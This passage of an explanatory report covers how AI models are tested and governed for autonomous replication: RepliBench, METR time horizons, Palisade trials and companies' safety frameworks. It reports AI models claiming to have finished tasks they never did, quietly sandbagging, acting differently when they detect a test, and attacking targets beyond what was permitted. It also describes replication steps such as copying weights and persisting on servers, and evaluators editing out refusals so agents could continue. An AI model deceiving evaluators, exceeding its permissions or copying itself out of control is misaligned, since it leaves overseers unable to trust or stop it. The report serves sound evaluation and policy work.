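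OpenAI published only a short account of ARC's check of GPT-4. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, from later in 2023, is much more detailed. The researchers built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files. Others included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing a small open-weight model on a rented server, and writing a script that restarts the agent whenever its machine reboots. One of the hardest was to fine-tune a language model to handle longer texts. The researchers picked tasks they considered easier than ARA, so a system capable of ARA should be able to do most or all of them.

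The agents finished only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and got many steps right, but they couldn't recover when something went wrong. In a simulated phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part, one agent took more than a hundred actions and researched a different person with the same name.

The researchers concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA. That conclusion seems safe, because the agents had failed at considerably easier tasks. The researchers were much less confident about the next generation of models, which they imagined would be developed with about 100 times as much effective computing power. They thought their tests could not give good assurance about such models unless developers also tested them partway through training.

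RepliBench, from the UK AI Security Institute, is more systematic. Black and colleagues started from the outcome, an AI system that replicates across the internet, and worked backwards through everything it would require. Engineers use a similar method, called fault tree analysis, to trace how a machine could fail. Black and colleagues arrived at four domains: obtaining resources, obtaining weights, replicating onto computers and persisting there. The domains contain 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks in total. Many families have easier and harder versions. In one, the agent has to move weights to another server under security measures that vary in strength.

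Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Black and colleagues tested in 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. Models did well where a task had a clear interface, such as renting a suitable server from a cloud company or sending cryptocurrency. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But no model passed a simple identity check, and the models struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues expected the identity check to become easier soon because image generators had improved since the tests.

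Those scores use a measure called pass@10, which is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10.

If a model passes a task when at least one of ten attempts succeeds, a model that succeeds on one attempt in five scores 89% (1 − 0.8^10). A model needs to succeed on only 6.7% of attempts to score 50%, so one that scores just above 50% may still fail more than nine attempts in ten.

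Whether ten attempts are too generous depends on the task. If one hosting company turns an agent away, the agent can try another, so its best result out of ten is a reasonable thing to measure. But an agent caught copying weights out of a data centre probably won't get nine more chances, so the success rate on the first attempt matters more for that task.

The RepliBench scores are also old. In Palisade's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a vulnerable server and set up a working model there in 81% of the runs it didn't refuse. Palisade's tasks differ too much from RepliBench's for an exact comparison, but scores from 2025 are a poor guide to what models could do at the end of 2026.

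### Trials of the whole process

Palisade and the Toronto researchers both ran end-to-end trials. With these, evaluators don't have to guess how separate skills combine, and a working copy at the end is direct evidence that an agent can complete every stage under the conditions of the test. But those conditions tend to be easy. Black and colleagues mention the complexity of realistic networks as a significant challenge for anyone building such a trial. The UK institute has worked on ControlArena, which simulates an AI laboratory with realistic security measures, as a first step towards harder trials.

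None of these trials required the agents to earn the rent for the machines they copied models to, and the agents in the business experiments didn't have to copy themselves. A complete trial would require an agent to do both on the open internet for months, replacing any accounts and servers it lost. Nobody could responsibly run that trial with a model that might succeed, so evaluators have to infer partly from other measurements whether a model could pass it. The most widely used of these measurements does not involve replication.

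### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For times of one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures.

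The curve uses the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. Going from one hour to two therefore counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from ten hours to 20. The formula is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))),

where log is the natural logarithm, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the part inside the exponential is zero and the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. The same formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

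odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so

(137 ÷ 25)^β = 4, which gives β = log 4 ÷ log 5.48 ≈ 0.815.

With h and β known, the formula gives a predicted success rate for a task of any length:

| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
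|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

Success rates are averages over many tasks. According to METR, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each has a 50% chance of success, the formula gives 99.9%. Retrying would help GPT-5 much less than this implies, because it would still fail at roughly a third of the tasks.

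The 80% horizon is usually several times shorter than the 50% horizon, and both success rates are well below what unattended upkeep would require. Suppose an agent must make one essential repair a week, and a single failure disables it permanently. With a 99% success rate per repair, it has a 59% chance of lasting a year (0.99^52), compared with about one in 110,000 at 80%. Real agents can often retry a failed repair, so the example understates their chances of lasting, but it shows how much the difference between 80% and 99% matters over a year.

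Extending GPT-5's curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A year of upkeep also isn't a year-long task in METR's sense. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Keeping a server running is mostly a series of short jobs, with an occasional problem that takes days. A model could therefore have the skill for most of the work well before its time horizon reached a month or a year, and still fail because it wasn't reliable enough.

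### The latest measurements

Horizons have grown quickly. The table's figures for Claude come from *How to game the METR plot*, which criticises how a few tasks can drive the estimates, and from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR changed its task set and corrected an error during this period, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
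|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | – |

METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post of November 20. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a news report on these results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the horizon. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, at the upper edge of that range.

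If GPT-6 Astra's success rate falls off as gradually as GPT-5's did, its 80% horizon is about

40 × 25 ÷ 137 ≈ 7.3 hours.

The estimates have become less certain as the horizons have grown, because METR has few very long tasks. At the start of the year, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update includes longer tasks, but their human times are mostly estimates too, as Faisal notes.

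*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post, tests how much this uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. METR ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, and allowing for those failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

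The doublings may not all represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI models, tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that take them 30. A model could therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to move from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range the relationship was close to METR's assumption, so this criticism applies more to the growth of earlier models than to the recent jump from hours to days.

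### Software tasks and messier work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can usually check the answer. An agent operating on its own would also have to fill in web forms, deal with customers, and notice if someone was looking for it.

The horizon can be very different for other kinds of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that it was 40–100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models saw poorly. At that ratio, a 40-hour horizon on software would correspond to between 24 minutes and an hour on these tasks. The gap has probably narrowed since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents computer use as one of the model's main strengths and reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests such tasks. Length also isn't always a good guide to difficulty. OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success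 rate and the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software jobs, although expensive jobs should generally take longer.

Work that passes an automatic check may still not be good enough to use. When METR (2025) gave an agent a few real software tasks, the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed human review. The November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing an AI evaluation for METR to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal, but METR judged none of the designs good enough to use. Epoch AI found something similar when it gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

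Naam (2026) makes the strongest claim of this sort in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam, an author and investor, used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate 80% horizons on the tasks their employees actually give to models. After an adjustment, the estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly six and nine hours.

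Part of that gap may come from how the comparison was made. Naam inferred the longer horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of measuring them directly, and employees at AI companies may give models unusually hard or vague tasks. But it is hard to explain all of a 30- or 40-fold gap this way, and the other results point in the same direction.

A rogue agent can check much of its own upkeep, such as whether a server is responding or a payment has arrived, and METR's time horizon may be a fair guide to how well a model would do that work. Finding customers and working out whether an investigator has noticed a particular account are messier tasks, and the horizon probably overstates how well a model would do them. Consistent with this, the agents that ran real businesses mostly failed to find customers.

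### When failure is evidence of inability

Developers can argue that a model is safe because it can't do something that independent operation requires. Black and colleagues designed RepliBench partly to support this argument. If they broke replication down into the right tasks, a model that can't do one or more of them probably can't replicate on its own.

The argument holds only if the failed task is necessary, and sometimes it isn't. A model that can't steal its weights can download them if they are public, as some of Palisade's agents did. An agent that can't pass an identity check could pay in cryptocurrency or find a person to open the account. RepliBench's task breakdown is more convincing for a closed model without human help than for an open-weight model helped by a criminal.

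The number of attempts matters too. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten times about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05.

GPT-5 produced no working copies in the 47 Palisade runs where it didn't refuse, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. That rate isn't very worrying for a single agent, but a thousand agents trying once each would produce about 60 copies.

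A model may also fail because of its harness. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, for instance by improving its tools or instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, with the standard harness and 99.9% with another set-up, according to EconoTimes (2026). Someone who saw only the lower score would have concluded that the model was unable to solve over a third of the test.

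METR tries to avoid this by choosing and adjusting a harness on a small set of practice tasks, then running the real test on different ones. Afterwards it checks whether the agent had a large enough budget and whether it cheated. This process typically takes at least one or two weeks. Criminals would have much longer to improve a harness for an open-weight model. METR also cautions that its published results aren't a complete record of the most capable models.

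The models' refusals were another obstacle in the 2023 tests. A person watched each run and, when an agent refused a step, edited the refusal so the agent could continue. This happened ten times in the phishing run, on about 6% of the agent's actions. The edits added no information about the task and were meant to imitate a model that had never learned to refuse, or one that somebody had fine-tuned for crime. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* still warns that its results don't set an upper limit on the risk, because fine-tuning could produce much more capable agents even if it wasn't aimed at replication.

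A model that quietly avoids a task is harder to deal with than one that openly refuses, because open refusals are easy to count. In RepliBench, some models claimed to have finished without doing anything, and others skipped a step that seemed unethical. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time when it tries, but quietly gives up in half of its runs. Its measured success rate is then 30%, and the runs it gave up on look like ordinary incompetence.

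Results are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. Black and colleagues saw models notice that they were in a simulated environment and then refuse to continue. A model can also become more willing to act when it thinks that nothing is real, as Anthropic found after Claude's attacks on real organisations. Because recognition can raise or lower a result, evaluators can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of percentage points.

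Evaluators can look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back, though a model doesn't necessarily write down its motives. They can also ask the developer what happened in training, which an outside evaluator can't easily find out alone. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. But the method relies on accurate answers from a company that wants to release the model, and METR expected that extending it to more capable models would take considerable work.

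### Why passing every part doesn't prove the whole

A model could pass all of RepliBench's task families and still be unable to replicate. Black and colleagues do not claim that success on every component guarantees success on the whole process.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Imagine that replication needs one success in each of the four domains, and that a model's pass@10 score is exactly 50% in each. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting through all four with ten tries at each is

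0.5^4 ≈ 6%.

With one try at each stage, the chance of completing all four is 0.067^4, or about one in 50,000. The real figure could be higher, because a model that is good at one stage tends to be good at the others. It could also be lower, because a mistake in an early stage may not cause trouble until later, when the agent has forgotten what it did.

The other reason is that the tests leave out some real-world difficulties. RepliBench uses simulated versions of services such as cloud providers and payment companies where it can, which keeps the tests safe and repeatable. A simulated cloud provider can require an emailed code, but it has no fraud department to close the account a week later. Simulated people may also be easier to persuade than real ones. Andon Labs' experiments give an idea of how large the difference can be. Some models made thousands of dollars in its simulated shop,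 while models from the same families lost money in its real businesses.

Researchers call a test saturated when models pass nearly all of it, at which point it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. A model with a perfect score may be slightly or far better than the test requires. A saturated test of a necessary skill also can't support an argument from inability any more, because the model has shown that it has the skill.

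Evaluators can respond by adding harder tasks, but building them and timing people on them is slow. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so a task set that is difficult enough in January may be nearly useless by December. To time a month-long task, at least one skilled person, and preferably several, would have to spend a month on it.

### From test results to a judgement

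When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's test results and explains why the developer thinks the model is safe enough to release. Outside evaluators sometimes contribute an assessment. METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, written in November 2025, shows how an evaluator can use a few measurements to judge the risk of rogue replication.

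METR started its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from its earlier conclusion about GPT-5, which was that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks through rogue replication or the automation of AI research. METR thought the new model was an incremental development because there had been no important change in its architecture, its training incentives or what it could access. Its time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was also in line with the existing trend. Other benchmarks, tasks that people scored by hand and the evaluators' own impressions were broadly consistent with this, so METR judged the model low-risk for both threats.

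The uncertainty in the horizon mattered little here. Even the top of the interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, is a long way from what rogue replication would probably take. One forum post credits METR with the view that it would take a 50% horizon of at least 40 hours. That is a secondhand figure, and METR's verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max clearly rested on more than one number, but it is useful for a rough calculation. Getting from 5 hours 50 minutes to 40 hours takes

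log₂(40 ÷ 5.83) ≈ 2.8 doublings,

or about ten months at the rate in the November 2026 update. Starting from the central estimate, it takes about 14 months.

A year later, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. An evaluator could no longer dismiss rogue replication just because the horizon was far too short. On this view, a long horizon on tidy software tasks would be necessary for replication but not sufficient, because the model could still fail at earning money or keeping accounts. The evaluator would have to demonstrate such a failure with direct tests hard enough that the model still failed them after a serious effort at elicitation.

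Alternatively, a developer can argue that a model wouldn't do the dangerous thing even though it could. OpenAI included evidence of this kind in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

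That is a large improvement, but it supports a narrower conclusion than evidence that the model lacked the ability would. For example, no violations in 100 runs would still be compatible with a violation rate of about 3%, and OpenAI's customers start far more than 100 runs. The result also depends on the model behaving the same way when it isn't being tested. It is of little use for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it to behave differently.

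Evaluators' independence is also a problem. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post. The arrangement gave METR information that an outsider wouldn't otherwise get, but it also gave OpenAI a say in what the public could read.

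## How developers and governments classify the risk

METR can judge a model low-risk, as it did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the developer decides whether to release it. Since 2023, the largest AI companies have set out how they will make such decisions in documents such as the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the *Preparedness Framework*. These safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. They later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy.

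Autonomous replication was one of the first dangers companies included in their frameworks. By early 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all stopped using it as a separate trigger for stronger safeguards, though broader categories such as sabotage and loss of control still cover it.

### How a safety framework works

A framework links a kind of harm to a decision. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, does this for cyberattacks in four parts:

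- **Risk category:** the model could make large, sophisticated cyberattacks easier.
- **Capability threshold:** the model could carry out damaging attacks by itself, for no more than human experts would cost.
- **Test:** the model solves, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours.
- **Required safeguards:** the developer protects the weights from most thieves before it builds such a model. Before release, it also checks the identity of customers who want the hacking skills and watches for misuse.

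Developers can't directly observe whether a model has reached the threshold, so they rely on a test. If the test is too hard, a model could reach the threshold before passing it, and the safeguards would come too late. Developers therefore try to design the test so that a model passes it before reaching the threshold.

Anthropic's first policy set a fixed safety margin. It measured progress in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. Models were meant to trigger the tests at one-sixth of the dangerous level, and Anthropic promised to repeat the tests each time effective compute quadrupled. A model that fell just short of triggering one round of tests would therefore trigger the next before it became dangerous. If the safeguards weren't ready by then, Anthropic would pause training.

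Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

### Anthropic's marker of 2023

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) named two general sources of catastrophic risk: misuse, and autonomy and replication. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude 2, its best model at the time, was at ASL-2.

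A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability". Anthropic defined these early signs as a 50% success rate on five tasks, which it called placeholders. Each task would take an expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it had to pass at least three tasks to meet the 50% threshold.

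This was a low bar. Suppose a model succeeds on only 10% of its attempts at each task. Its chance of passing any one task is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.651, so its chance of passing at least three is

10 × 0.651³ × 0.349² + 5 × 0.651⁴ × 0.349 + 0.651⁵ ≈ 0.77.

A model that passed only 10% of the time would probably reach Anthropic's warning threshold. Anthropic set the threshold this low because it expected that somebody could easily improve such a model.

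Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to survive in the real world or to get past even simple security. It worried more that somebody would steal the weights, and that later improvements might then allow the model to survive and spread. The main safeguard was therefore security meant to make theft unlikely for criminals and other non-state attackers, and expensive for governments.

The policy also included Anthropic's early guess that an ASL-4 model might be "unambiguously capable of replicating, accumulating resources, and avoiding being shut down", though people could still stop it with a focused effort. A system that could survive for a long time against concerted human resistance might belong at a higher level.

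One weakness of the marker was that it defined the ability by the score. If Anthropic's own tests failed to bring out what a model could do, the model would by definition show no early signs of replication.

### From trigger to checkpoint

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, turned the trigger into a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities. Anthropic measured these abilities with ordinary software engineering tasks that, again, take a person two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it more thoroughly and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but no safeguard would follow automatically.

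The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, still includes the company's explanation. Anthropic had originally wanted "some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats", but it now believed that replication abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. The same update added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development. Anthropic feared that such a speedup could cause rapid, unpredictable advances and outpace its ability to evaluate new risks.

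Air and colleagues point out that Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on February 24, dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic had previously committed to pausing if it couldn't put in place the safeguards that a threshold required. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

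Even if Anthropic had kept a threshold for replication, that threshold would therefore have had less force than in 2023. The company still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on December 2. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. A misaligned system has aims its developers didn't intend.

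Anthropic's misalignment threshold comes closest to covering self-replication. It applies to models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". It must also be plausible that such a model could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mostly to models working inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors. A model that could rent servers and copy itself, but lacked extensive access to sensitive assets, would not necessarily meet it.

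A model, or Anthropic's models together, can meet the research threshold in two ways. They could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress could double in speed for reasons that plausibly come from automation. Doubling has a precise meaning here. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute grows by a factor of 9. A year at double speed contains two such years of progress, so effective compute would grow by

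9 × 9 = 81.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026 and concedes that it has been hard to define measurably. The old replication marker was crude, but anyone with the tasks could have checked the score.

### What Anthropic's risk reports assess instead

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models and its defences together. The first, the February *Risk Report* (2026), discusses eight main pathways by which a model could commit harmful sabotage. The fifth is "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", in which a model copies its own weights out of the company and then runs by itself. The sixth is a lasting rogue deployment inside the company.

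Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. It did not believe that the model had dangerous, coherent goals, or that it could deceive people well enough to invalidate the evidence about its goals. The rating also relied on monitoring and security. This assessment is broader than the 2023 marker, which measured only what a model could do, because it can account for a well-guarded data centre or a model that shows no tendency to escape. But it also depends far more on Anthropic's judgement, and outsiders can't check a rating of "very low" the way they could check a score of 50%.

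The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) renamed the category "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The rating rose from "very low" to "low", according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR reviewed this part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. Still, accepting a veto is a large concession for an independent reviewer. Anthropic's policy on formal external reviews would restrict reviewers only from publishing confidential information, and METR expects different terms in future.

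In November, Anthropic announced that it had reached the research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 10 stock-market filing in which the company based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing covers the company's research as a whole rather than a single model.

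Some of the measures Anthropic plans for this threshold would also make it harder for a model to leave the company's systems. Anthropic wants to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, including by its own models. It also plans ambitious research on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers.

### OpenAI's change in 2025

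OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, made model autonomy one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It rated models from Low to Critical in each category. A model that could reliably rent and set up a server would rate Medium on autonomy, and one that could profitably "survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction would rate Critical. OpenAI would release only models that rated Medium or below after safeguards, and would stop developing a model that remained Critical.

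On paper, OpenAI's policy was stricter than Anthropic's because it could have stopped development altogether if a model showed it could survive independently. However, OpenAI's threshold for this ability was much harder to meet than Anthropic's five tasks.

In January 2025, OpenAI rated its o3-mini model Medium on autonomy, the first of its models to reach that level. In April, the second version of OpenAI's framework dropped autonomy as a category. It tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Autonomous replication and adaptation became a "research category", as did sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI studies research categories but sets no thresholds for them that could delay a release.

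The 2025 definition is also narrower, covering only a model that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, all without using abilities from the tracked categories. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A rogue population of models that caused harm by hacking would therefore fall under the cybersecurity category. Replication would count as a separate risk only if a model could cause severe harm by other means, such as fraud on an enormous scale.

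OpenAI said it would track a risk if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Replication fits some of these criteria poorly. No test can yet measure the whole process on the open internet, and the damage from a slowly growing population of copies might be gradual, at least at first. But if nobody could shut that population down, it would be impossible to undo.

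OpenAI changed its procedures again in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI describes using safety cases, or structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A safety case can cover replication without a separate threshold, since the developer has to explain why the model couldn't escape or wouldn't try. Whether it does in practice depends on which dangers the reviewers insist it address.

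### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had the clearest definition of the three. A model would reach the framework's autonomy threshold if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". This definition covers both self-maintenance and copying but leaves out stealing the weights.

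The next version, in February 2025, dropped that threshold and added two levels of "instrumental reasoning", which concern whether a model understands its situation and can act secretly. A model reaches the lower level when it is aware and stealthy enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards. The company's main response is to monitor the model's written reasoning automatically. In September 2025, it extended the framework to cover misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

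These thresholds would cover different models. A model that openly rented servers and sold translations might have met the 2024 threshold without being stealthy. A model could meet the 2025 threshold if it could hide its intentions from its overseers, even if it couldn't earn any money.

Microsoft and Meta published their first frameworks in February 2025. Microsoft's tracks "advanced autonomy", meaning the ability to do expert work without supervision, including AI research. Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. The omission of replication was notable because Meta was then releasing the weights of its best models, so anyone could have tried to make them replicate.

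The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, by contrast, kept self-replication as a separate risk, with the green, yellow and red zones it used to rate the overloaded-service tests. In 2024, the Chinese government's cybersecurity standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* that listed AI acquiring outside resources and replicating itself among the risks of future systems. The framework is broad guidance and sets no test or threshold.

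### Did the companies relax the rules as models improved?

The companies have a reasonable case for the change, because other thresholds may already require the security that a replication trigger would. This was true at Anthropic, which put ASL-3 safeguards in place for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because of the risk of biological weapons. Opus 4.6 had them as well.

The low bar set in 2023 also turned out to be far below real independence. Recent models would almost certainly have met Anthropic's marker if the company had kept it, but those that ran real businesses mostly lost money.

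Automated research and sabotage may also be more dangerous. Anthropic argues that if AI research sped up enough, all the other threats could develop very quickly, and a saboteur inside an AI company has more resources than a rogue copy does.

*AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year*, a critical piece from Live in the Future, compares the rise in Palisade's success rates with the policy changes and concludes that the guardrails came down "in near-perfect lockstep with the capabilities going up". It blames commercial incentives, because the skills that make a model good at replicating also make it valuable to customers.

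The dates don't support this very well. Anthropic downgraded replication in October 2024, seven months before it released the oldest Claude model in Palisade's tests. Palisade published its results only in May 2026. Live in the Future estimates a success rate of about 40% for early 2026, although Opus 4.5, the best Claude model released before then, had managed 16%. Its timeline also places May 2025 before late 2024.

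OpenAI abolished its autonomy category three months after o3-mini became its first model to reach Medium, which was two levels below Critical. The timing looks bad, but o3-mini got that rating because it was better at coding and research engineering, which the new self-improvement category still covers.

A better criticism, which doesn't depend on the dates, is that Anthropic removed its low threshold for replication when it could have replaced it with a higher one. Its explanation applied only to replication abilities "at the levels we initially considered", which leaves open whether a more capable replicator would need stronger safeguards. The 2023 policy had sketched such a level under ASL-4, but no threshold in the current policy describes a model that can survive and spread in the real world.

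A model that is a mediocre researcher and can't design a weapon, but is patient, reliable and good at small frauds, might be able to support itself and make copies without crossing any of Anthropic's four thresholds. Few such models, if any, seem to exist yet, so a high threshold for replication would place little burden on developers for now. It would commit them to a response before a model reached it, and would matter most for open-weight models.

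### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm across society. It presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves as one possible source of this risk, but the preamble explains the law and doesn't create duties. *Live in the Future* is therefore only partly right that the Act doesn't address self-replication.

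The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, details the EU AI Act's rules, and developers can sign it to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed, while Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

METR, whose example framework draws mainly on the Code, describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Self-replication is one of several possible causes, along with deception, self-improvement, power-seeking and resistance to having its goals changed. The Code therefore requires developers to consider replication but doesn't set a level at which it becomes unacceptable. Each developer defines its own risk tiers, including at least one that its models haven't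 reached, and may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.

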